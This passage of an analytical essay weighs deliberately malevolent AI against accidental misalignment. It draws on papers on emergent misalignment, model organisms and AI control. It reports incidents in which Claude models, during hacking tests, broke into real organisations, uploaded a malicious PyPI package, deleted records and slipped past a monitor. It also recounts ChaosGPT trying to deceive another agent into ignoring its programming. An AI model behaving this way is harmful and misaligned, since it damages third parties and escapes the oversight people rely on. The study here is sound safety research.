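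AI companies seem to worry about misuse by their customers too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several developers also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

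Some of what Brundage and colleagues expected has happened. They saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones, and they expected people to use them for impersonation. In one study that the report describes, listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80 per cent of the time. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and fake video to trick executives into transferring millions. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to get better at finding weaknesses in software. In one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers now use AI in their operations.

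It is harder to say how much crime AI has added. The monthly number of incidents involving AI-generated content in the OECD's monitoring database has risen considerably since 2021, but the rise could partly reflect a greater willingness to report, while many victims stay quiet out of embarrassment. It is also unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cyberspace, since both can use software that looks for vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues left that question open in 2018, and it was still open in the 2026 report.

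### Sorting the eleven builders

Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote their list before these categories became standard. The table sorts their entries by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions, then by Critch and Russell's questions.

| Entry | Misuse, accident or structural risk | Critch and Russell's category |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Misuse or structural, depending on why it wants the weapons | State weaponisation |
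| Governments | Misuse | State weaponisation |
| Corporations | Misuse, with competition as a contributing cause | Criminal weaponisation, or wilful indifference if the harm is a side effect |
| Villains | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation, unless they run a state |
| Black hats | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation, unless they work for a state |
| Doomsday cults | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation |
| Depressed people | None fits well | Criminal weaponisation, which is misleading |
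| Psychopaths | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation |
| Criminals | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation, or wilful indifference |
| AI risk deniers | Accident | Worse than expected |
| Unethical AI safety researchers | Mixed | Wilful indifference |

Seven of the eleven are misuse and one is an accident. The military, depressed people and safety researchers resist sorting.

Pistono and Yampolskiy named dominance as the military's motive, which suggests misuse. But a defence ministry that only wanted to keep up with its rivals would build much the same robot soldiers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If generals everywhere think like this, the risk is structural, and replacing one of them with someone less aggressive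 will not change much.

The depressed person intends the harm, so it is not an accident. But Brundage and colleagues limit malicious use to attacks on someone else's security, which excludes a person who wants only to die. The definition in the 2026 report covers any deliberate harm, though calling this person a malicious actor would be wrong.

Unethical safety researchers fall under all three headings. Making a dangerous system on purpose is misuse, the pressure to win funding is structural, and if the system caused a disaster larger than the scare they wanted, that would be partly an accident. They fit better in Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference, which covers people who accept harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.

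The risk deniers are easier to sort, but some people would dispute calling the disasters they cause accidents. In a forum debate titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant held that a disaster caused by negligence is not an accident, and another suggested placing such disasters between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that "accident" already implies blame when a company releases a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. If Shah is right about how people use the word, calling a careless denier's disaster an accident does not excuse the denier.

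None of the eleven is purely structural, which is unsurprising in a list of culprits. However, Pistono and Yampolskiy stressed how numerous these actors would be, and numbers matter to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Stopping one villain might prevent his plan, but if one black hat is arrested, plenty of others remain. The amount of hacking depends more on how cheap and profitable it is than on any one hacker, so a court can treat a crime as misuse while a government making policy treats the same crime as structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges this kind of overlap and warns that reserving the term "structural risk" for cases in which structural causes are especially important leaves its boundaries vague.

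### What the change of question kept, gained and lost

Misuse researchers kept Yampolskiy's main point, that the human wish to do harm is itself a cause of danger. They also repeated his complaint that the subject was neglected. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively, and that writers on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to unintentional problems such as algorithmic bias. By 2026 the most widely supported report on AI safety had a section on misuse. Most of this attention went to people who use AI to do harm, rather than to people who design harmful AI. Slattery and colleagues likewise collected far more risks of harmful use than of harmful design.

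The new question also made the subject easier to test. Pistono and Yampolskiy gave no dates, so no particular year could prove them wrong. Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, to 2023, and readers can compare their expectations with cases that police, companies and researchers have recorded. Those cases involve money, victims and identifiable methods, not a machine that wants to destroy humanity, and many would have worried a fraud investigator in 2010.

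The misuse view mainly left out the builder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe remark that the misuse perspective directs attention to a malicious person's motives, incentives and access. Restricting access works if somebody trustworthy decides who gets it, so *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests offering dangerous systems only through controlled cloud services, with checks on customers. These controls don't restrict a malevolent builder, who already has access to his own system.

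This neglect is understandable, because developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while almost anyone can use one. But many people fall between builder and user. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where nobody is monitoring them. Someone who downloads such a model and asks it for help with a fraud is a user, but if he retrains it to defraud people by itself, he becomes a builder, even though he did not develop the model from scratch. Pistono and Yampolskiy foresaw such conversions in 2016.

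Writers on misuse also neglected systems that keep doing harm on their own. When a fraudster with a cloned voice gives up or goes to prison, his fraud stops. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined an AI that could run a network of companies whose employees did not know what controlled them. It would hire people partly to avoid suspicion, and arresting its maker might not stop it. Brundage and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover the maker's original decision, but they said little about what would happen after he was gone.

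### A kind of misuse or a cause of misalignment

Researchers disagree about how to classify someone who deliberately creates a harmful AI. Critch and Russell classify him as misusing AI. On this view, he wants harm and uses a machine to cause it, as a poisoner uses poison. The system is aligned with him, so it makes little sense to blame a failure of alignment. This view suggests the remedies that societies already use against dangerous people, such as criminal law, deterrence and security.

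The other answer is that he is one of the causes of misaligned AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy describe an unfriendly AI as one whose values and goals are misaligned with those of humanity, whether it is hostile or only indifferent to human needs. By that standard, an AI that a cult builds to kill people is misaligned with humanity even if it does exactly what the cult wants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that loss of control can be accidental or intentional. Its example of the intentional kind is people deciding to release highly agentic systems.

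*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the danger as both malicious use and rogue AI. Its discussion of malicious use includes a person who releases a rogue agent. Its chapter on rogue AIs describes a bad actor who gives his agents ambitious goals and too little supervision, and they begin to seek power. The paper cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that someone like Vladimir Putin might do this.

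Both answers can be right, because the situation can change. While the maker can still call his system off, he is misusing an obedient machine, and the best way to stop it may be to stop him. Once he has lost control of it or given control away, everybody else faces a system that nobody can direct, and it doesn't much matter to them that somebody planned it. Such a case should be classed as both misuse and loss of control, since otherwise researchers on each side may leave it to the other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that systems might come to oppose human oversight through deliberate design, but covers only cases that no human intended. That is a sensible limit for one paper, but researchers who study how customers misuse chatbots are unlikely to take up the cases it leaves out.

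Some of the research on unintended loss of control would still apply to a deliberate release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes a system's capabilities, such as whether it can copy itself or resist being shut down, from its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses them. Tests of capability are relevant whoever releases the system, but tests of propensity are much less so. They measure how a company's model behaves after the company has tried to make it safe, and a malevolent builder could train the same model to behave differently.

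## The view that unintended misalignment is the greater danger

A company can try hard to make a harmless AI system and still end up with a dangerous one. Many safety researchers worry about this more than about malice. They think the builder's competence matters more than the builder's character, since well-meaning and malicious builders can make the same mistakes, and a system with the wrong goal can do great harm without any hostility toward people.

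### Lethal without hatred

Most of Torres's paper is about people who might want to destroy the world, but Torres also argues that a superintelligence would more likely destroy humanity because people happened to be in its way. Yampolskiy and Fox had already described such a machine competing with people for matter and energy.

This fear rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power, resources and staying in operation are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to pursue them. People would be in its way if they could switch it off or wanted the same resources. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends this reasoning against two objections.

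One objection, which they take from the philosopher Sharadin, is that enormous power may be little better than a moderate amount. Taking over the world has drawbacks, and an AI may do better with a method that suits its particular goal. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for a machine far superior to people, and that more resources would always help it achieve goals with no limit in time or space. A machine that can do many things at once could also use the specialised method while seeking power.

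The other objection is that an AI may have no single goal to maximise. Training might instead give it many habits, triggered by different situations, as with much human behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is too useful for a very capable system to lack, and that the habits rewarded in training could include seeking power. They call the argument credible but not proven, and accept that systems with limited goals, or with habits instead of plans, might be less dangerous. A careful builder might therefore reduce the danger by choosing such a design, but a malevolent one would have no reason to.

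However, careful builders may not stay careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence, each will be tempted to cut back on safety practices and regulation. Humanity could then lose control of AI even though neither government wanted that and every engineer meant well.

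### Error and terror

Torres distinguishes terror, or deliberate catastrophe, from error, or accidental catastrophe, and thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by error. Biology has some precedents. An American government laboratory once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have started with a laboratory mistake in the 1970s.

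Torres illustrated the idea with a calculation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a hypothetical world of 10 billion people, only 500 have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that all 500 avoid the mistake for a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. The chance that somebody presses the button is therefore about 99 per cent, even though nobody intends harm.

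The multiplication is valid only if the 500 people make their mistakes independently. If the danger is a fault in the button itself that sets off either every button or none, having 500 of them does not increase the risk. The result also depends heavily on how many people have access and how careful they are.

| People with access | Accident rate per decade | Chance that somebody presses the button |
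|---|---|---|
| 500, independent | 1 per cent each | 99.3 per cent |
| 500, independent | 0.1 per cent each | 39.4 per cent |
| 50, independent | 1 per cent each | 39.5 per cent |
| 5, independent | 1 per cent each | 4.9 per cent |
| 500 in ten laboratories, where colleagues err together | 1 per cent per laboratory | 9.6 per cent |
| 500 who all err together | 1 per cent for the whole group | 1 per cent |

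Simple precautions help too. If pressing the button took two people, and the 500 worked in 250 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair would slip in the same decade would be about 2.5 per cent. This precaution works less well against malice, because a determined person can trick or recruit a partner.

Fewer people would want to press the button, but each of them would be more likely to do it. If five of them each had a 10 per cent chance per decade of succeeding, the chance of disaster in a decade would be 41 per cent. To match the 500 careless people, each of the five would need a chance of about 63 per cent.

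The formula also implies that when anyone with access can press the button at will, malice is as dangerous as error only if about one in a hundred of those people wants everybody dead. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one person in a million in the general population wants this. If the 500 were a random sample, the chance that they included even one such person would be 0.05 per cent. Such people would try harder than others to get access, but they would have to be 10,000 times as common among the 500 as in the population to match the danger from error.

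Torres's numbers are made up, so the calculation cannot show that error is the larger risk. It does show that anyone who considers the intentional pathway the greater risk has to claim either that accidents are very rare or that malevolent people are very good at getting access. The two dangers also overlap. Torres points out that a doomsday cult might release a pathogen by accident while preparing for its chosen day, and that a state hoping to win a nuclear war might misjudge how many missiles would cause a nuclear winter.

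Torres sees no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding mistakes, so on this view choosing better people would not solve the problem either. Althaus and Baumann would probably disagree about leaders, since they associate dark traits with risk-taking.

Advanced AI is only loosely like the button. A handful of companies build the most capable models, which suggests using the row with five people. But each model runs as a great many copies, all with the same faults.

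### Harm without a malicious builder in 2026

Some accidents of this kind have now happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had misconfigured them and left the connection open.

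The incidents occurred in seven runs involving four models. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

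Anthropic had already described three of the incidents in July. It then regarded them mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September its researchers no longer took those statements at face value. They reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue and that it had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything.

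The models had received safety training, although Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible. Some weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct. No one involved was malicious, and the company was trying to please its customers.

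One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected malevolent builders to equip their systems with defences, but here a model got past a safeguard without anyone planning it.

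The tests did not isolate the problem perfectly, because someone had told the models to hack something. Anthropic separates harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own, and these cases involve a little of each. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation, however, because internet access was on deliberately in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that test, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Other companies have had similar trouble. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, the president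 of METR, which evaluates AI systems, discussed an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, as well as patterns across the industry.

The incidents also show that real accidents are far from independent. One firm's error opened internet access in all four cases, and four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Counting seven runs as seven chances of disaster would therefore exaggerate the number of things that went wrong. But a shared fault in a model that millions of people use could cause harm in many places at once. Anthropic found improvement in newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors did so about 30 per cent of the time.

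### Whether malice needs solved alignment

These engineers wanted a well-behaved system and did not quite get one. A malevolent builder would have the same difficulty installing a chosen goal, and might train a system to be cruel but end up with one that only pursues making paperclips. The result would depend largely on chance for him, as it would for a well-meaning laboratory, and his malice would make little difference to it.

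Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply a version of this argument to people who want to use advanced AI to seize power. Operators cannot steer an artificial general intelligence through a long plan, such as setting up a totalitarian state, unless it is at least partly aligned with them. Catastrophic misuse therefore seems to require alignment. Their definition of misuse covers designers who build a system around their own malevolent goals, as well as users who make harmful requests.

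The argument works well for a builder who wants to be a dictator but badly for one who wants to kill everyone. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, almost any superintelligence outside human control might kill everyone, so the second builder would only need to build one without precautions, whatever its goal. His project would be about as dangerous as a careless laboratory's, and for the same reason.

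A broader reply is that crude harmful aims tolerate error better than good ones do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung remark that people need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals an AI might have would be bad for us. In an invented example, a good future depends on ten separate things, and a designer has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Her chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A dictator who needs his system to get ten things right has the same odds. Someone who only wants to ruin the future could copy the first designer's work exactly and succeed about 65 per cent of the time.

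That example makes ruin look easy, but it also makes malice look unnecessary, since most of the ruin would happen anyway. According to the reply, malice matters more when the aim is suffering. A torturer's system has to keep its victims alive and able to feel pain, which takes more precision than killing them, and an error might kill them quickly. On the other hand, a garbled version of a tyrant's aims might be worse than anything he would have approved. Nobody knows how much precision it takes to cause suffering rather than death, and this affects how much a malevolent builder could add to the danger from accidents.

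A malevolent builder may also need the system to keep up with changes in his aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its makers' current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match when the makers change their minds. Static alignment could be enough for a cult whose prophecy never changes, but a dictator who makes new enemies and falls out with old friends needs dynamic alignment, or his system will eventually serve aims he no longer has. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training methods produce.

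### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

If building a malevolent AI does require alignment, research that prevents accidents may also help malevolent people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is plausibly true of several methods in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Companies use the method to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a criminal. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model, for example to make it more honest, and can also be used to make it less honest. The developers of constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback in place of people, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

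Safety researchers often want AI systems that people can easily correct, a quality known as corrigibility, so that they can repair mistakes. This presents a similar difficulty, because a new owner who can change a system's goals can also use it for a massacre. A strongly independent AI that was determined not to let anyone misuse it would avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to stop if its own goals were wrong.

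Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think reducing one danger must always increase the other. Alignment comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough not to seize power without obeying every order. But a partly aligned system could also be obedient enough to carry out a catastrophic order and still be liable to take over. The two also favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, and they expect slower competition between developers to reduce both risks. They call the matter speculative and admit they looked at only a few techniques.

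This argument suggests that the relative danger of accident and malice may change over time. A dictator cannot rely on a poorly aligned AI, so as alignment improves, his plans become more practical while accidents become rarer. Researchers who succeed in reducing accidental misalignment could therefore make Yampolskiy's concern about malevolent AI the more important one.

### Emergent misalignment

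Experiments on existing language models give some idea of how easily harmful behaviour appears. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and recommended eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

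*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Their most informative control presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and a model fine-tuned on that version showed little of the broader misconduct. The code alone therefore did not cause the misconduct, and the apparent purpose of the person supplying it seems to have mattered a great deal.

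One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad conduct brings out a nasty one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this by identifying a pattern of internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated subjects. Removing the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Similarly, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five internal components most closely associated with the misconduct were the same in every model fine-tuned for the study.

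Researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice on various subjects, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with examples that look harmless individually. The rates are hard to compare because each group has used its own models and data, and often fewer than fifty questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore applied one procedure to eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data. Their 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity. They left out test items on the subject of the fine-tuning, since a model that has learned to give bad medical advice can be expected to give more of it.

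For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misconduct, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the wording of the test questions explains the effect. Two models fine-tuned on harmful data could have nearly the same overall rate of misconduct but quite different faults. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each data set, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

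Other researchers question how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when the paper controlled for answer length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misconduct was broad but uneven across questions.

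The experiments support both sides of the dispute about malice. They weaken the claim that a malevolent builder would need alignment to be solved first, because a person with modest means could make an existing model broadly nasty without specifying in detail what he wanted. They also strengthen the case for worrying about accidents, since a company could do the same thing unintentionally by training on carelessly chosen data. Anthropic reports that learning to cheat on flawed training exercises can make a model seriously misaligned.

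The resulting systems are a long way from what Pistono and Yampolskiy feared. A model that recommends murder in one answer out of five and is polite in the other four would be of little use to a dictator or a cult. Giving a harmful answer is also much easier than carrying out a harmful plan over months. Coherent malice appears harder to produce, even on purpose. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the difficulty of making "coherently or subtly misaligned research models" as one reason to expect no such misalignment in the released model. This evidence is about existing methods and models, and it could change as both improve.

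### Researchers who build misaligned models

Safety researchers now openly and routinely make misaligned models, which they call model organisms after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study. AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes the purpose as understanding how misalignment arises and whether researchers can remove it. A naturally occurring case would be less useful, because researchers would not know for certain what was wrong with the model or when the fault began. If they create the fault themselves, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

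In one such exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams of colleagues to find it. The three teams that could study the model's training data succeeded. In a later experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it showed no sign of a self-preservation goal. Such experiments can show that ordinary training mistakes can lead to serious misconduct, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose the conditions.

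Taken literally, the definition of malevolent AI covers some of these models, because their builders deliberately gave them harmful aims. The builders don't want the models to cause harm, however. The unethical safety researchers on Pistono and Yampolskiy's 2016 list would build much the same thing for money. The list treated building misaligned models as suspicious, but this has since become a standard method and is no longer evidence of bad faith.

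The suspicion about money remains reasonable, because an alarming result attracts attention and probably funding, whether or not anyone has exaggerated it. The best protection is replication. Rao and colleagues repeated the work on emergent misalignment, confirming the basic effect but disputing some of the claims made about it. Domingues and colleagues have published their code, which makes their results easier to check. Pistono and Yampolskiy had asked for solutions to come before the release of problematic code, but researchers have only partial solutions to emergent misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, the remedies so far reduce the misconduct without eliminating it, and some merely hide it, so that the model passes the usual tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

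## Whether anyone has both the wish and the means

Safety researchers who train misaligned models know how to make a harmful AI but don't want it to hurt anyone. The intentional pathway, in which an AI becomes dangerous because somebody wanted it to, requires someone who has this ability and also wants to cause harm. The evidence on whether such people exist varies widely by type of actor, and some of the best predates modern AI.

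### Aum Shinrikyo

Of the doomsday cults, Aum Shinrikyo probably came closest to having both the wish and the means. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive that anyone has uncovered outside a state. It draws on a study by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues, who interviewed senior members, some of them on death row.

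Shoko Asahara founded the group in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. He first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek thinks the trigger for this last step was the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, instead says the cult wanted political power and could not get it legitimately. He says it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995 to kill as many policemen as possible, because it had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings. Neither account describes a group that wanted everyone dead, which agrees with what members told the interviewer FJehn cites.

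The cult had plenty of money and staff. One of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion in March 1995, and Olson estimates that it had between 20,000 and 40,000 members worldwide. It was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced. One of them, Fumihiro Joyu, had specialised in artificial intelligence in the Japanese space programme, and Asahara put him in charge of the Russian branch. The cult built a factory meant to produce thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year. An accident shut it down in summer 1994, and the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers to restart it.

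Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks killed far fewer people than the size of its factory suggests it hoped to kill. The first, in Matsumoto in 1994, was aimed at three judges hearing a lawsuit against the cult and killed seven people. Olson counted 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured in the Tokyo attack, and later accounts give 13 dead.

The biological programme failed completely. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a review of a different cult's use of salmonella, reports that Aum tried ten times to spread biological agents in a city. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained an agent that could hurt anyone, and that if it had, it would have failed at one of several later stages. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked tacit knowledge, the kind of skill people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The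 leaders were also easily distracted. They were fascinated by plasma guns and sent members to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine. In one attempt, shortly before the subway attack, a member decided not to load the sprayers.

A cult that tried to build an advanced AI from nothing would probably fail the way Aum did. On paper, $1.5 billion would pay for training a leading model today, but training one also takes many experienced experts working together for months, and Aum's money did not buy it such experts.

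Aum is a poorer guide to what would happen if a cult altered a model that somebody else had trained. A downloaded model carries much of its makers' skill, whereas a stolen laboratory sample doesn't come with the laboratory's experience. The results are also easier to check, since someone who retrains a model can find out within minutes whether it has become hostile and can cheaply try again. Aum's members tested one of their products on mice, saw no effect and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. Retraining a model is also easier to hide, because it produces nothing that neighbours would notice. Aum's neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, though they did not test them until after the subway attack.

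The cult's experience also shows that people who want to kill will switch to whatever works. By 1994 the cult had replaced biological weapons with sarin as its main weapon. Terrorists strongly prefer guns and bombs, and the Rajneeshee review cites an estimate that only one in 5,000 terrorist attacks has involved biological agents. A cult that wants deaths has no reason to prefer a malevolent AI unless the AI would kill more people, or kill more reliably, than the alternatives.

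Asahara's failures led him to decide that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. He was wrong about the motive, but he had evidently paid attention to the warnings. Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper, which newspapers reported as instructions for making a malevolent AI, was a public warning of the same type.

### People who want everyone dead

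Torres found in 2016 that no notable group had combined a wish to die with a wish for everybody else to die, though some had come close. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed themselves believing that an alien spacecraft would collect them, but they did not try to kill anyone else. Apocalyptic groups such as Aum and Islamic State were willing to kill on a huge scale but expected the faithful to be rewarded. Torres thought the culture already contained the ingredients for a group that wanted both, and that one might emerge.

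The terrorism specialists Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) found in *Existential Terrorism* that several groups had wanted to wipe out humanity or civilisation, but that "their ambition has historically vastly outweighed their capability". One of them, RISE, planned to kill off the human race and repopulate the planet with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Its members would have refused to press Torres's doomsday button because they intended to survive.

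Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that, among roughly 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private philosophy. But doing so is much harder alone than in a group, and a group needs a shared ideology. Love, family loyalty and thrill-seeking draw people into ordinary terrorist groups but are unlikely to lead anyone to help end the world. Few ideologies could do so, which is a real protection as long as exterminating humanity takes more than one person.

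The closest case since Torres wrote is the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to the clinic and died in the explosion. According to Lawfare, four other people were injured, and the FBI says he was intent on "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". He called himself a promortalist, someone who holds that it is better not to exist. He therefore seems to have had both wishes in Torres's test, but he destroyed only one building.

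According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2025), prosecutors charged a second man with sending Bartkus chemicals for explosives and said the man shared Bartkus's views. If prosecutors were right, the ideology had already produced some of the cooperation that Kallenborn and Ackerman thought would be rare, though on a far smaller scale than in a group like Aum.

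The same announcement says that Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives nearly four months before the attack. This was ordinary misuse. He had the kind of motive a malevolent builder would have, but nothing in the case suggests he tried to build or alter an AI system.

Nobody has made a proper count of people like Bartkus. The closest figures are for a category the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremism. According to NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, the FBI had more than 250 open investigations into people affiliated with it. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of them in this category (PolitiFact). He said the people in it are violent out of a deep hatred of society.

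With an American population of about 340 million, 250 investigations would be one for every 1.4 million people, but that is not the proportion of people who want everyone dead. Just Security objects that most perpetrators of nihilistic violence want to hurt a particular number of people or become notorious in their online communities. It also objects that hatred of society describes most extremists, including white supremacists, who hate it for being multicultural, and jihadists, who hate it for its religious pluralism. The count therefore includes many people who would not kill everyone if they could. It also leaves out anyone the FBI has not noticed.

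AI could increase the number of people who want to do great harm, as well as the harm they can do. FJehn cites research on British elections suggesting that extremism grows when people feel threatened, and some researchers expect AI to create new grievances by taking jobs and isolating people.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 someone tried, or pretended to try, to make an AI destroy humanity. The person used Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos, manipulating people and attaining immortality. The user set it to run continuously until it had achieved them and posted a video of the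 results on YouTube.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes how ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then decided to post about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers interested in such weapons. It started a second AI agent to help with the research, but this agent replied that it was devoted to peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming, and when this didn't work, it went back to searching the web. It posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers and had no other effect on the world.

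ChaosGPT failed mainly because its language model, GPT-3.5, could not break a huge goal into workable steps. ChaosGPT could write files, run code and browse the web, which is enough for a capable agent to do some damage, but it used these abilities to read about bombs. Its goals also made little sense together, because destroying humanity would leave no one to dominate.

ChaosGPT counts as malevolent AI in the narrow sense, but only its instructions were malicious. It used the same model that OpenAI sold to everybody, through OpenAI's ordinary service, so the company could have cut it off at any time. It is also doubtful whether the person behind it wanted the harm, since making a video for YouTube suggests that he or she wanted an audience.

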